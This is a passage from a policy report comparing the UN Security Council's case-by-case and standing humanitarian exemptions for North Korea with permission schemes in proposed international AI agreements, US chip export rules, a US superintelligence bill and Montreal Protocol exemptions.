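The United States apparently told other members that it was holding the requests because it was reviewing its policy on North Korea. An aid organisation can do nothing about a policy review, whereas it could at least try to answer the concern about diversion that Nikki Haley raised in 2018.

There were some reasons for a pause. A new administration may want to decide its North Korea policy before it consents to anything, and the earlier exemptions stayed valid in the meantime. UNICEF, for example, could import medical equipment and vehicles worth about $1.6 million until 23 September 2025, according to NK News' *UN aid groups receive OK to send health care, farming equipment*. Monitoring had also become harder, with the Panel gone and foreign aid workers shut out. But the committee had approved the FAO and UNICEF requests reported in January 2025 under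 those same conditions, which were no better when it released the 17 projects a year later.

Diplomacy had changed, though. The South Korean newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, cited in Kim's Reuters article, reported that President Trump had personally approved the American decision. Trump was due to visit China in April, and Washington and Seoul reportedly hoped to use the trip to restart talks with Kim Jong Un, according to *UN to give sanction exemptions on North Korea aid projects* (2026), an AFP report in Dhaka Tribune. Hours before news of the approvals came out, a senior South Korean official had promised "new progress" on North Korea within days.

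The policy review may simply have finished, but if it ended in a decision to seek talks, the explanation is much the same. The evidence is circumstantial, as it was for the January 2019 release, which also came shortly before a hoped-for summit.

South Korea wanted the approvals because President Lee Jae-myung had been trying to improve relations with the North since he took office in June 2025. A foreign ministry official told AFP that Seoul had made "various efforts" to get aid through. It is not publicly known how much these efforts influenced Washington. Lee's office said that aid should continue whatever the political situation, and added that it hoped the North would "reciprocate our government's efforts for peaceful coexistence".

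38 North's *The Case for Enabling Nongovernmental Engagement with North Korea* (2026) objects that humanitarian cooperation "is not a political tool". The objection applies to the hold and almost as much to the release, because a government that lets aid through as a friendly gesture can stop it again if the gesture fails.

### Approvals after February 2026

In May 2026 the committee approved a shipment from the South Korean government. It was to contain 1,431 medical items in 166 categories for a hospital in Pyongyang, according to IANS's *North Korea rebuffs Seoul's medical aid offer as 'insult'* (2026). The equipment was worth $6.75 million, according to Nikolaev's *Ким Е Чжон* (2026), and Seoul planned to send it through China by the end of November, once Pyongyang agreed.

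On 18 September the committee cleared IGNIS Community to ship medical equipment for children with developmental disabilities. It was the first exemption the committee had confirmed in four months (Reddy, 2026, *US nonprofit cleared to send medical equipment for North Korean children*). The gap may mean that a member was holding requests again, or that few organisations were applying, perhaps because they had been unable to get their staff into the country for years.

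### Obstacles outside the committee

North Korea is the most important of these. Its trade with China returned to pre-pandemic levels in 2025, so the border was open to cargo, but North Korea still kept aid workers out. The International Maritime Organization staff who arrived on 17 November 2025 for a technical audit were the first international UN staff to enter since the head of FAO visited in July 2024. An aid agency could not have kept a promise to the committee to check on its pumps regularly.

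Pyongyang can also refuse the goods. South Korea announced its medical shipment on 7 October 2026. The next day Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, said the equipment "cannot enter our territory". She repeated the refusal on 9 October and linked the offer to a dispute over a mine explosion that had injured three South Korean soldiers, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korean leader's sister again pushes back against Seoul's medical aid offer* (2026).

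Part of her complaint was about the application. Xinhua's *Senior DPRK official rebuffs Seoul's medical aid offer as "grave provocation"* (2026) reports that she called it an insult that Seoul had told the committee about the North's "lack of medicines and medical equipment". But applicants have to justify an exemption, and they can hardly do that for hospital equipment without saying that a hospital lacks it. With a standing exemption, Seoul would not have had to tell the committee about the shortages. She would probably have refused the aid anyway, since she also said that the North had "nothing to exchange" with the South.

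Another obstacle is that a charity's own government can block aid the committee has approved by refusing a permit. NK News' *UN extends sanctions exemption request for NGO to send aid* describes a case from before Lee took office. The committee extended a South Korean charity's exemption to send machine parts, but the charity said its own government would not let it contact its North Korean partners to arrange the delivery.

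In June 2026, four months after it lifted its hold, the United States tightened its own rules. The Treasury listed medical devices that exporters can no longer send to North Korea under a general licence, according to IANS's *US tightens licensing requirements for certain medical device exports to N. Korea* (2026). The list includes oxygen generators, some imaging equipment and pumps that move more than one litre a minute. An American charity now needs a specific licence for these devices, even if the committee has approved them.

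Customs and banks come last, but either can still stop a delivery. Under the guidance, applicants should give customs officers a translated list of the approved goods where English is not an official language, and respect limits on carrying cash. The banking channel that the committee said it was working on in 2020 still did not exist in 2023.

These obstacles make it hard to say how much aid the American hold prevented. Some of the 17 projects might not have reached anyone in 2025 even if the committee had approved them promptly. But the nine months at the committee were a separate delay, which the United States could have ended on its own at any time.

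### One committee, two procedures

North Korea allows an unusually direct comparison between the two kinds of exemption. Since December 2022, the same committee has applied a standing exemption to the asset freeze and case-by-case consent to the trade bans, for the same country and often for the same project. The committee's 15 governments were just as divided over payments as over goods such as pumps, and the United States was reviewing its whole policy. The United States could hold requests for the goods, but to stop a UN agency's payments it would have needed a new Council resolution, which Russia or China could have vetoed.

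This is good evidence about who could stop what, but much weaker evidence about results, because no public figures show how many payments aid organisations made in North Korea under the standing exemption. There may have been very few, with no banking channel and no foreign staff in the country. Permission to pay for unloading is also of little use while the pump is on hold.

The comparison also does not show that the Council could safely treat the pumps like the payments. A small fee adds little to North Korea's income, but a drilling rig or a lorry may be hard for its army to get. A government could reasonably accept a standing exemption for the fee and still want to examine the lorry, but that does not explain why it should also examine oxygen equipment or water filters.

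## Permitted computing and research in proposed AI agreements

Proposed agreements on advanced AI would forbid the largest training runs and some research, and would leave many present uses of AI alone. For the work in between, which needs permission, the drafters have to choose, as the Security Council did, between requiring applications and granting standing exemptions. Researchers and campaigners wrote these drafts, and no government has adopted one. The most detailed is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group. They want to postpone superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at all mental tasks, possibly for decades, because they fear that it would kill everyone if companies built it with present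 methods.

### Why the drafts count chips and operations

A developer trains an AI model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its answers improve. Anyone with the finished model can run it without further training. A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run above which a ban or duty applies. For example, sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, reach 10²² operations in just over a week.

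Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. A developer can, however, estimate the number of training operations in advance, and inspectors can look for the chips that perform them, which are expensive and come from very few factories.

Like the customs codes in the North Korean trade ban, a compute threshold is easy to check but a poor guide to danger. A model that reads X-rays and a general-purpose model can take the same number of operations to train. The threshold also becomes a worse guide over time, because better methods cut the operations needed for a given capability to about a third each year, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years. This improvement in methods is their main reason for restricting research as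 well as computing.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* bases the thresholds on uncertainty about how much computing a dangerous model needs. A reader replying to MIRI on the forum LessWrong thought the plan should depend on what governments can enforce. If 10²⁰ operations were enough for superintelligence, which the reader considered possible, one H100 chip could train it in about 27 hours, and no inspectors could prevent that.

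### What the MIRI draft allows

The draft creates a coalition of states with two organs. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, sets policy. A technical body under a Director-General applies the limits day to day.

| Activity | What defines the permission | Who decides | Deadline for the decision | What must be reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | Quantity | Nobody | Not needed | Nothing |
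| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Quantity, using approved methods only | US and Chinese inspectors, who must both agree | None | All code and data, and the expected number of operations |
| Special carve-outs, for example for medical technology | Purpose | The Director-General, unless the US or China vetoes it | None | Not stated |
| Running existing models | Type of use | Nobody, as long as inspectors can verify the use | Not needed | A register of large chip clusters, every 90 days |
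| Research on specific applications | Purpose | Nobody, unless the technical body classes it as restricted | None for questions about the boundary | Nothing, unless the research is restricted |

Training above 10²⁴ operations is banned unless a carve-out allows it. Further training of a model that predates the agreement is banned above 10²³ operations. Many such models are free to download, so governments can't recall them, but governments can stop large modifications.

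The upper limit was strict even in 2025. By the middle of that year, 50 to 100 models had exceeded it, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about 3×10²⁴ operations. But if methods have kept improving threefold a year, a run of 10²⁴ operations in late 2026 would produce a model about as good as DeepSeek-V3. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, kept the same limits. The notes to the web version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, describe the numbers as best guesses.

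The permission to run existing models would keep today's chatbots available, but it is less secure than it looks. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) must be in a declared, monitored facility. If the technical body decides it cannot tell permitted from prohibited use there, the owner has to switch the chips off. The permission also rests on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models could not do much to advance AI research. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would have to control the use of models that could do more. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this part of the draft probably needs revisiting first.

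### Approval for a medium-sized training run

A university hospital may want to train a model on its own scans. The draft permits and encourages medical diagnosis, so the research itself is unrestricted. But if the training takes 5×10²² operations, or about five weeks on 16 H100s, the hospital needs the consent of both the United States and China. Similarly, an aid agency in North Korea can pay a port fee freely but has to apply for an exemption to import a pump.

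The hospital's government reports the run to the technical body before it starts and gives the staff supervised access to all the data, which here means patient records. The technical body can refuse the run if it does not get enough access. Inspectors from both countries then come to the data centre, check that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and give their approval in writing. (The draft calls this list the AI Technique Whitelist, but it is unlike the whitelists for aid goods, because a run that uses only listed methods still needs approval.)

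Under the MIRI draft, either inspector may withhold approval or demand changes, with no deadline and no requirement to give a reason. The hospital can't start until both inspectors approve, whereas under the UN's no-objection procedure a shipment goes ahead if every member stays silent. The inspectors could also receive many applications, since a run on only 16 chips crosses the lower threshold in a little over a week.

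The draft does set short deadlines for suspected violations. An accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the Executive Council orders an inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. The drafters evidently worried much more about delays that might hide a secret project than about delays to permitted work.

If the American inspector refused the hospital, the hospital's government could probably use the same complaints procedure, which covers any concern about how the agreement is applied. The United States would have to give that government an explanation within five days. The next step would be the Executive Council, but it acts only by consensus, so the United States could block a decision against its own inspector.

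After approval, the technical body can still ask for copies of the model during training. If it sees worrying abilities or behaviour, it can pause the run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe. But it also agrees in advance on small changes that the hospital may make without asking again. The 1718 Committee's guidance has no such provision for an aid organisation whose supplier changes a model of pump.

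### Carve-outs and changes to the limits

Under the draft, the Director-General could make this easier by creating a carve-out for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology or any other activity the Director-General considers safe. A carve-out can allow supervised runs above 10²⁴ operations, or give runs in the monitored band a "presumption of approval" from the technical body. That presumption would be close to a standing exemption, but the draft doesn't specify whether it binds the two inspectors, whose written approval the hospital would still seem to need.

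The draft does not specify who may request a carve-out, what the request should contain or how long the Director-General has to answer. A carve-out stands unless the United States or China vetoes it, and the veto has no time limit. Read literally, the draft would let either country cancel a carve-out years after hospitals began to rely on it.

The thresholds change in much the same way. The Director-General proposes a new number, and either country can veto it. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can change the number immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. So one country can end an emergency restriction by withholding its consent. The draft does not say whether the Director-General could then reimpose the restriction for another 30 days.

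The Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus alone. Other parties can recommend amendments and attend a review conference every three years. The Council can admit more members, each with a veto, but even then only American and Chinese inspectors approve training runs.

### Research under the MIRI draft

The draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four types:

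- better ways of training general-purpose AI, if they would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing it needs
- training methods that work outside monitored facilities or get around the thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The technical body classes each restricted activity as either "controlled", meaning researchers may do it under monitoring, or "prohibited". States must not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. They must also penalise researchers who break the rules on restricted work, and must set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

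Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, materials or climate models, remains unrestricted if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". That condition is hard to apply in advance. A chemist who finds a cheaper way to train a protein model may have found one that works for any model. Research on making AI safe, which the pause is meant to allow time for, raises the same problem, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful and capable.

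Researchers can ask the technical body's Research Controls division where the boundary is. Every party has a representative in this division, so it is the only place where countries other than the United States and China take part directly. But the draft sets no voting rule for the division and no deadline for its answers. The draft is also slightly inconsistent about how the boundary can change. The article on research refers to the ordinary procedure for technical changes, but that article is not on the list of articles the procedure covers.

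### Other draft treaties

*New AI safety treaty paper out* summarises a proposal that is less strict than the MIRI draft. Both set a compute threshold, but this proposal would by default allow training runs above it under rigorous oversight instead of banning them. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

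An earlier draft from 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, has two thresholds. States would regulate AI above a "Danger Threshold" and ban it above a higher "Moratorium Threshold". The ban would cover possession and use as well as development, so a model above the limit would have to be switched off, whereas the MIRI draft would let people keep running it. The 2023 draft also counts 32-bit operations, while the MIRI draft mostly counts 16-bit ones, which are faster and less precise, so the same number would set a different limit in each.

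The policy paper behind the 2023 draft suggested exempting one organisation, a "Multinational AGI Consortium", from the cap, but the treaty text left this out. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks.) A commenter on *International treaty for global compute caps* welcomed the omission, arguing that if nobody knows how to build such a system safely, it does not matter who builds it. Resolution 2664 relies heavily on who is acting, because a UN agency that pays a port fee is more trustworthy than an unknown charity. In the commenter's view, a trustworthy developer does not remove the danger in AI, because the danger comes from the product.

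Governments might also begin with a less restrictive agreement. Scher and colleagues outline a path that starts with voluntary disclosure, then has the United States and China notify each other of large training runs, and only later adds bans. A duty to notify doesn't need an exceptions procedure, because nobody has to wait for approval.

### American licences for AI chips

The United States already uses export licences to decide who may have large amounts of AI computing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issues the licences, and no other government has a vote. The rules use "total processing performance" (TPP) as the measure of computing capacity, and an H100 chip has a TPP of 15,824.

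In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar or weaker chips. Among other things, the exporter must show that the total capacity exported will not exceed half of what goes to customers in the United States, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The rule also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment and the applicant to list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places. The cap applies to total exports, so a harmless customer could be refused because others had ordered too much.

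The American rules have also included several standing exceptions. In 2023 the government exempted chips for consumer products and let exporters send some chips just below the restricted level if they notified it first (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). From October 2024 a data centre that passed one security review could receive chips without a separate licence for each order (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*).

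Two more followed in January 2025, under a worldwide licensing scheme called the AI Diffusion Rule. The first, defined by quantity, allowed a buyer up to 26,900,000 TPP a year (about 1,700 H100s), according to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework*. The buyer also had to provide a certification and report when it reached the limit, and shipments of 3,200,000 TPP or more (about 200 H100s) required advance notice, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The second, defined by actor and purpose, covered private companies that develop, make or store the chips, unless they were located or headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

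In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and in November 2026 it formally removed most of the rule. It kept the exception for chip manufacturers but apparently not the one for small quantities. The UN exemption for aid is much harder to withdraw than standing exceptions like these, because ending it takes a new Council resolution rather than a decision by one government.

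### Remote access since November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent it in another country. In May 2026 the US government confirmed that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needs a licence to receive the chips, wherever the subsidiary is (Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)), but the confirmation did not cover renting.

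A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that supplying chips to a data centre now requires a licence if the supplier knows that it will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries.

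Below that level, no licence is needed under this part of the rule, so the threshold works as a standing exemption by quantity. It equals about 758 H100s, 47 times the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. On MIRI's assumptions about speed, that many chips could pass 10²⁴ operations, the level at which MIRI would ban training, in about 15 days. The American limit is meant to slow particular countries, while MIRI's is meant to stop everybody.

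The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of linked centres that share work. A customer could perhaps rent just under the limit at several unlinked centres, though it would be hard to train one large model that way. MIRI's definition of a cluster is meant to prevent this by including any chips networked to work together.

The purpose of the computing matters much less. A Chinese hospital and a Chinese AI laboratory count towards the same limit. A "commercial recommender exception" evidently covers systems that recommend products or videos. Another exception depends on the buyer. The rule newly requires licences for chips sent to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but if a qualifying buyer has American headquarters or an American parent company, the exporter needs no licence and only has to report the transaction.

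Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The deadline binds only the applicant, so if officials take four months over an application, the data centre still faces the restrictions.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a US bill that defines its ban by what an AI system can do, rather than by the number of chips or operations. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a federal regulator sets safety rules. It would also direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The bill has not become law.

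Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, give two definitions, and a system that meets either one is banned:

- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

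One objection is that these definitions could ban AI that people already use, and it is a strong objection to the first definition. That definition covers systems that merely match people, which most researchers call AGI, while superintelligence usually means something well beyond AGI. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Companies have reasons to exaggerate, but a prosecutor could quote his remark.

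A defender could answer that present models still fail at things most people find easy. The definition does not settle this, because it leaves open whether "human" means an average person or an expert, and how many tasks make a broad range. The wording about easy modification widens the definition further, since a company would have to consider what others might turn its model into.

The second definition is closer to MIRI's, under which superintelligence is AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. But "undermining" a government requires much less capability than destroying humanity, and a model that is good at hacking or propaganda might be able to do it.

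The scope matters more in this bill than in the MIRI draft because the bill's ban covers deployment. If an existing model met either definition, its owner would have to withdraw it. Developers would also have trouble knowing in advance whether a new model was legal. Scher and colleagues chose to count operations instead because of this problem.

The bill would create a cabinet-level agency to regulate advanced AI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Sanders and Casar say the pause would last until the agency was running and had rules and a process for reviewing models. What developers could do after the pause would therefore depend on the agency, and a delay in setting it up would prolong the pause for every project the pause covers, whatever the project's purpose.

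## Whether a standing exemption could work for computing and research

Suppose that 15 governments review 2,000 requests a year, and each independently holds 5% of them. If a request needs all 15 to let it pass, its chance of getting through is 0.95 to the 15th power, or about 46%. The other 54%, about 1,073 requests a year, face at least one hold. If a standing exemption covers 90% of the requests, the governments review only 200 and hold about 107.

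### When one member holds everything

Real governments do not act independently. The United States placed about nine in ten of the holds on Iraqi contracts, and in 2025 it apparently held every request for North Korea from a UN agency. The 15 governments in the example place a total of 1,500 holds, many on the same requests. Those holds would stop 75% of requests if one government placed them all, each on a different request, but only 5% if all 15 governments always objected to the same requests.

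The exemption also reduces the number that a single government can hold from all 2,000 to at most 200. This limit is a better argument for a standing exemption than the figure of 107, because it does not depend on a guess about how often governments object.

The exemption helps only if it covers requests that governments would otherwise hold. If governments hold just 100 of the 2,000 requests and the exemption covers none of those 100, it has no effect on holds. The first lists of approved goods for Iraq had this weakness, since they mostly covered goods that few governments worried about.

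The governments could also keep reviewing every request but require more than one of them to support a hold. If a hold needs two governments, the share of requests they stop falls from 54% to 17%, or about 342 a year. If it needs three, they stop about 72 a year, fewer than under the exemption. These figures again assume that each government decides independently, but a powerful government can often find an ally, as the United States did with Britain over Iraq.

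The MIRI draft gives the review of medium-sized training runs to just two inspectors, one American and one Chinese. If each refused 5% of the runs, they would stop fewer than 10% in total. Each would have to refuse about a third to block as large a share as the 15 governments do in the example. But the two countries are rivals, and either inspector could refuse every run.

### Which of Resolution 2664's safeguards carry over

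Researchers have already compared AI agreements with older treaties. Scher and colleagues cite arms-control and environmental treaties as precedents for many clauses of the MIRI draft. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) draws lessons for AI from case studies of security agreements, and Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks at the provisions for ending treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer. The comparison with aid exemptions, the arithmetic above and the test of four designs below are this report's own analysis.

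Resolution 2664 limits its exemption by naming the organisations that can use it, restricting its purpose, asking for due diligence and arranging for reports. For the ISIL and Al-Qaida sanctions, the exemption also began with a two-year trial.

**Named organisations.** An AI agreement could exempt universities, hospitals and government safety institutes by name. This protects less than it does with aid, because a trustworthy developer can still lose control of what it makes. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, and that the largest freely available models are files of about one terabyte. A dishonest employee could carry one out on a portable drive. (Barnett also co-wrote the MIRI draft, so the two are not independent.)

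A list of names also favours whoever is already on it. Resolution 2664 leaves out charities that have only private donors, and a list of AI developers would probably leave out new companies and universities the negotiators had never heard of. The organisations on the list would have little reason to add others. Inspectors do need names to know whom to visit, but a register that anyone can join would also provide them.

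Unlike a sack of flour, the same chips can serve almost any purpose. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the computing used for ordinary projects with the computing used for misuse. It finds that the computing needed for one biomedical experiment, which predicts the structure of proteins, could instead produce hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content, where a piece is an image, a word or part of a word of text, or a single spoken word in a cloned voice.

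Safety research is the hardest case. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, notes that a cloud provider can see whether a customer is training or running a model, but has more difficulty telling safety research from research on making models more capable. Some genuine safety research also makes models more capable. A purpose test works much better for a narrow product, because an inspector can check that a model marks tumours on a scan and does nothing else. Barnett would permit training in narrow, safe fields if monitors can verify what the chips are doing.

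The due diligence standard only requires aid organisations to make reasonable efforts to keep the benefit to sanctioned groups small, and the Council accepts some losses. Unlike stolen food, a stolen model can be copied without limit. Barnett argues that no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy, and therefore rates the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model as "almost impossible" to reverse.

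This is a good reason to make diligence a binding condition for larger training runs, with the security checks done before training starts, but not to burden small ones. A university training a model too weak to do serious harm does not need a guarded building. Similarly, a charity paying a routine cost such as a port fee does not need the investigative capacity of an intelligence service.

The UN's information on diversion comes largely from the organisations that use the exemption. Governments now rely on developers in much the same way for information about AI training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reviews the EU's AI Act, a 2023 US executive order and Britain's voluntary testing, and finds that none of them created an independent technical check on the computing that developers report. A developer could also split one large training run between several sites so that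 each part stayed below the reporting threshold.

AI reporting could become more reliable than aid reporting, because chips leave physical evidence. Inspectors can measure a data centre's power use and network traffic, and they can rerun a sample of the work that its owner declared. Aid agencies have no equivalent way to check what a convoy driver in Somalia paid at each checkpoint. To deal with organisations that split a large run into smaller ones, the agreement could require an annual total from each organisation as well as a figure for each run.

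**A trial period.** The Council could have ended its trial of the humanitarian exemption in December 2024, which would have made the exempted payments unlawful again. Ending an AI exemption would stop new training, but the models already trained under it would remain. A training run of a given size would also become more powerful during the trial. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a run on the last day of a two-year trial would achieve as much as a run with nine times the computing on the first day.

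Finke discusses time limits on the restrictions themselves. A fixed date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but developers who expect the restrictions to lapse can use the time to prepare, and lobbyists can organise around the date. If an exemption had the time limit instead, hospitals and companies would lobby for renewal rather than expiry, much as aid organisations did in 2024. A trial could still be worthwhile for small and medium-sized runs if the drafters specified beforehand what would count as failure, which the Council did not do.

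### How fast a fixed threshold loosens

The MIRI draft's permission for runs of up to 10²² operations is a standing exemption defined by quantity. As methods improve, developers can do more within that limit every year. Scher and colleagues assume a threefold yearly improvement, but other estimates differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of twofold to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual models directly and finds a median of about tenfold, but its estimates run from twofold to 400-fold, and it warns that the method is unreliable. Barnett cites estimates between threefold and 60-fold.

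The table shows how long it would be, at some of these rates, before an unmonitored run of 10²² operations could produce what now takes 10²⁴ operations, the level of the MIRI draft's ban.

| Improvement per year | Where the figure comes from | Time until 10²² does the work of today's 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | Low end, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | Scher and colleagues | 4.2 years |
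| 6 times | High end, *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.6 years |
| 10 times | Median, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 2 years |
| 60 times | High end, Barnett | 1.1 years |

The true figure for small runs may be nearer the top of the table. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it measures to the switch to the transformer design, which most language models now use, and to a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes help more as the amount of computing grows. If that is right, small runs have gained less from better methods than the averages suggest. But the 88% rests on extrapolation, so it would be unwise to base a threshold on it. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research should also slow improvement in methods, if governments can enforce them.

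Drafters could make the threshold fall automatically, for example to a third of its level each year. A government that wanted a looser limit would then have to win agreement to stop the cut, whereas under the MIRI draft either the United States or China can veto a cut. But after three years the limit would be about 4×10²⁰ operations, which 16 H100 chips can perform in six and a half hours, and much ordinary university and business work would need permission. *Small models, big threats* raises this objection to lowering thresholds to prevent the misuse of small models.

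### Counting chips

Computing is easier to count than most of what sanctions committees worry about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

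Knowing who owns the chips does not show where they are. Epoch AI located the buildings that house only 15% of them, although it looked only for large, visible sites. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. On the MIRI draft's assumptions about speed, 10,000 H100s would pass 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. A secret site just small enough for satellites to miss could therefore break the ban in little more than a day, so inspectors would also need sales records, informants and access to buildings.

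Koopmanschap and Barten expect governments to be able to monitor known sites and track new chips even if the threshold falls a long way. As it falls, efforts to find hidden chips fail first. This is a serious problem for any agreement with a low threshold, but case-by-case review would not help, because people who hide their chips will not apply for permission to use them.

Small runs also carry less risk. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so a run of 10²² is at most a ten-thousandth as large. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that models trained at this scale had so far appeared harmless. A small model can still produce fraud and propaganda in bulk, but an agreement against superintelligence has a different aim, and ordinary criminal law already covers fraud.

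Case-by-case review would give governments the same opportunity for political holds that they have had on sanctions committees, and a stronger motive. A government gains nothing commercially by delaying a water pump, but it might gain a good deal by delaying a rival's medical software. A hold in the 1718 Committee can last nine months, which is longer than the lead of about seven months that Finke estimates American models have over Chinese ones.

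### Laboratory chemicals under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has long combined a standing exemption with case-by-case review.

A country that wants to make a banned chemical for an "essential" use has to apply. The UN Environment Programme's *Decision IV/25* sets out the test. Health, safety or the functioning of society must depend on the use, and there must be no acceptable substitute. For most chemicals, the country applies at least nine months before the treaty's members meet. A technical panel examines the application and reports at least three months before the meeting, and the members then decide.

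Laboratories do not go through this process because a general exemption lets them use the chemicals for calibrating equipment, analysing samples and similar work, under conditions in UNEP's *Annex II*. The chemicals must be at least 99% pure, and most must be 99.5% pure. Suppliers may sell them only in containers or cylinders smaller than three litres, or in tiny glass ampoules, labelled for laboratory use only. Governments report the quantities and uses every year.

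These conditions make the exempt product a bad choice for the forbidden use, so nobody has to judge a chemist's intentions. Nobody would refill a supermarket's refrigerators from small bottles of laboratory-grade chemicals. Something similar is possible with AI chips. With the training methods of 2025, chips need much faster connections to train a large model than to run one, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could limit a data centre to running existing models. A new training method that needs less communication would weaken this safeguard, which is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research on such methods.

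For years the treaty's members narrowed the laboratory exemption as substitutes appeared. They removed forensic fingerprinting, tests for tar in road surfaces and several other uses (UNEP, 2019). They later extended the exemption indefinitely but kept the right to review it. The reasons recorded in UNEP's *Decision XXXI/5* are that laboratories worldwide had used less than 160 tonnes in four years, and that the paperwork was out of proportion to the environmental benefit. Each country still had to change its own law, as EPA (2021) did in the United States, where the exemption would otherwise have expired that December.

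The case-by-case exemptions have shrunk instead. Those for asthma inhalers have ended, according to UNEP's *Appendix II*. Methyl bromide, a pesticide, has a separate "critical use" procedure, and UNEP told the treaty's compliance committee that only one country still had an exemption under it for 2024. Canada received one for 2025 and promised not to request another for 2026, according to the decision UNEP published.

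Case-by-case review can encourage applicants to find alternatives, a benefit that the aid cases do not show. Applicants for methyl bromide exemptions had to show that they were looking for alternatives, and over time most stopped applying. A reviewer under an AI agreement could likewise ask a hospital whether an existing model would meet its needs before letting it train a new one. Better pesticides and inhalers might have appeared anyway, but having to apply every year must have given farmers and manufacturers a reason to switch.

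The treaty also has a standing permission that went wrong. It does not restrict ozone-damaging chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. The negotiators assumed that about 0.5% would leak and that this use would decline. Refindustry's *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery* reports a study by Stefan Reimann and colleagues, which estimates that 3.6% typically leaks, about seven times as much, and that these emissions could delay the recovery of part of the ozone layer by seven years. A compute threshold depends on a similar assumption about how much a developer can do with 10²² operations. An agreement could state that assumption and require a new decision on the exemption once tests show that the assumption no longer holds.

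### Permitted purposes under the Chemical Weapons Convention

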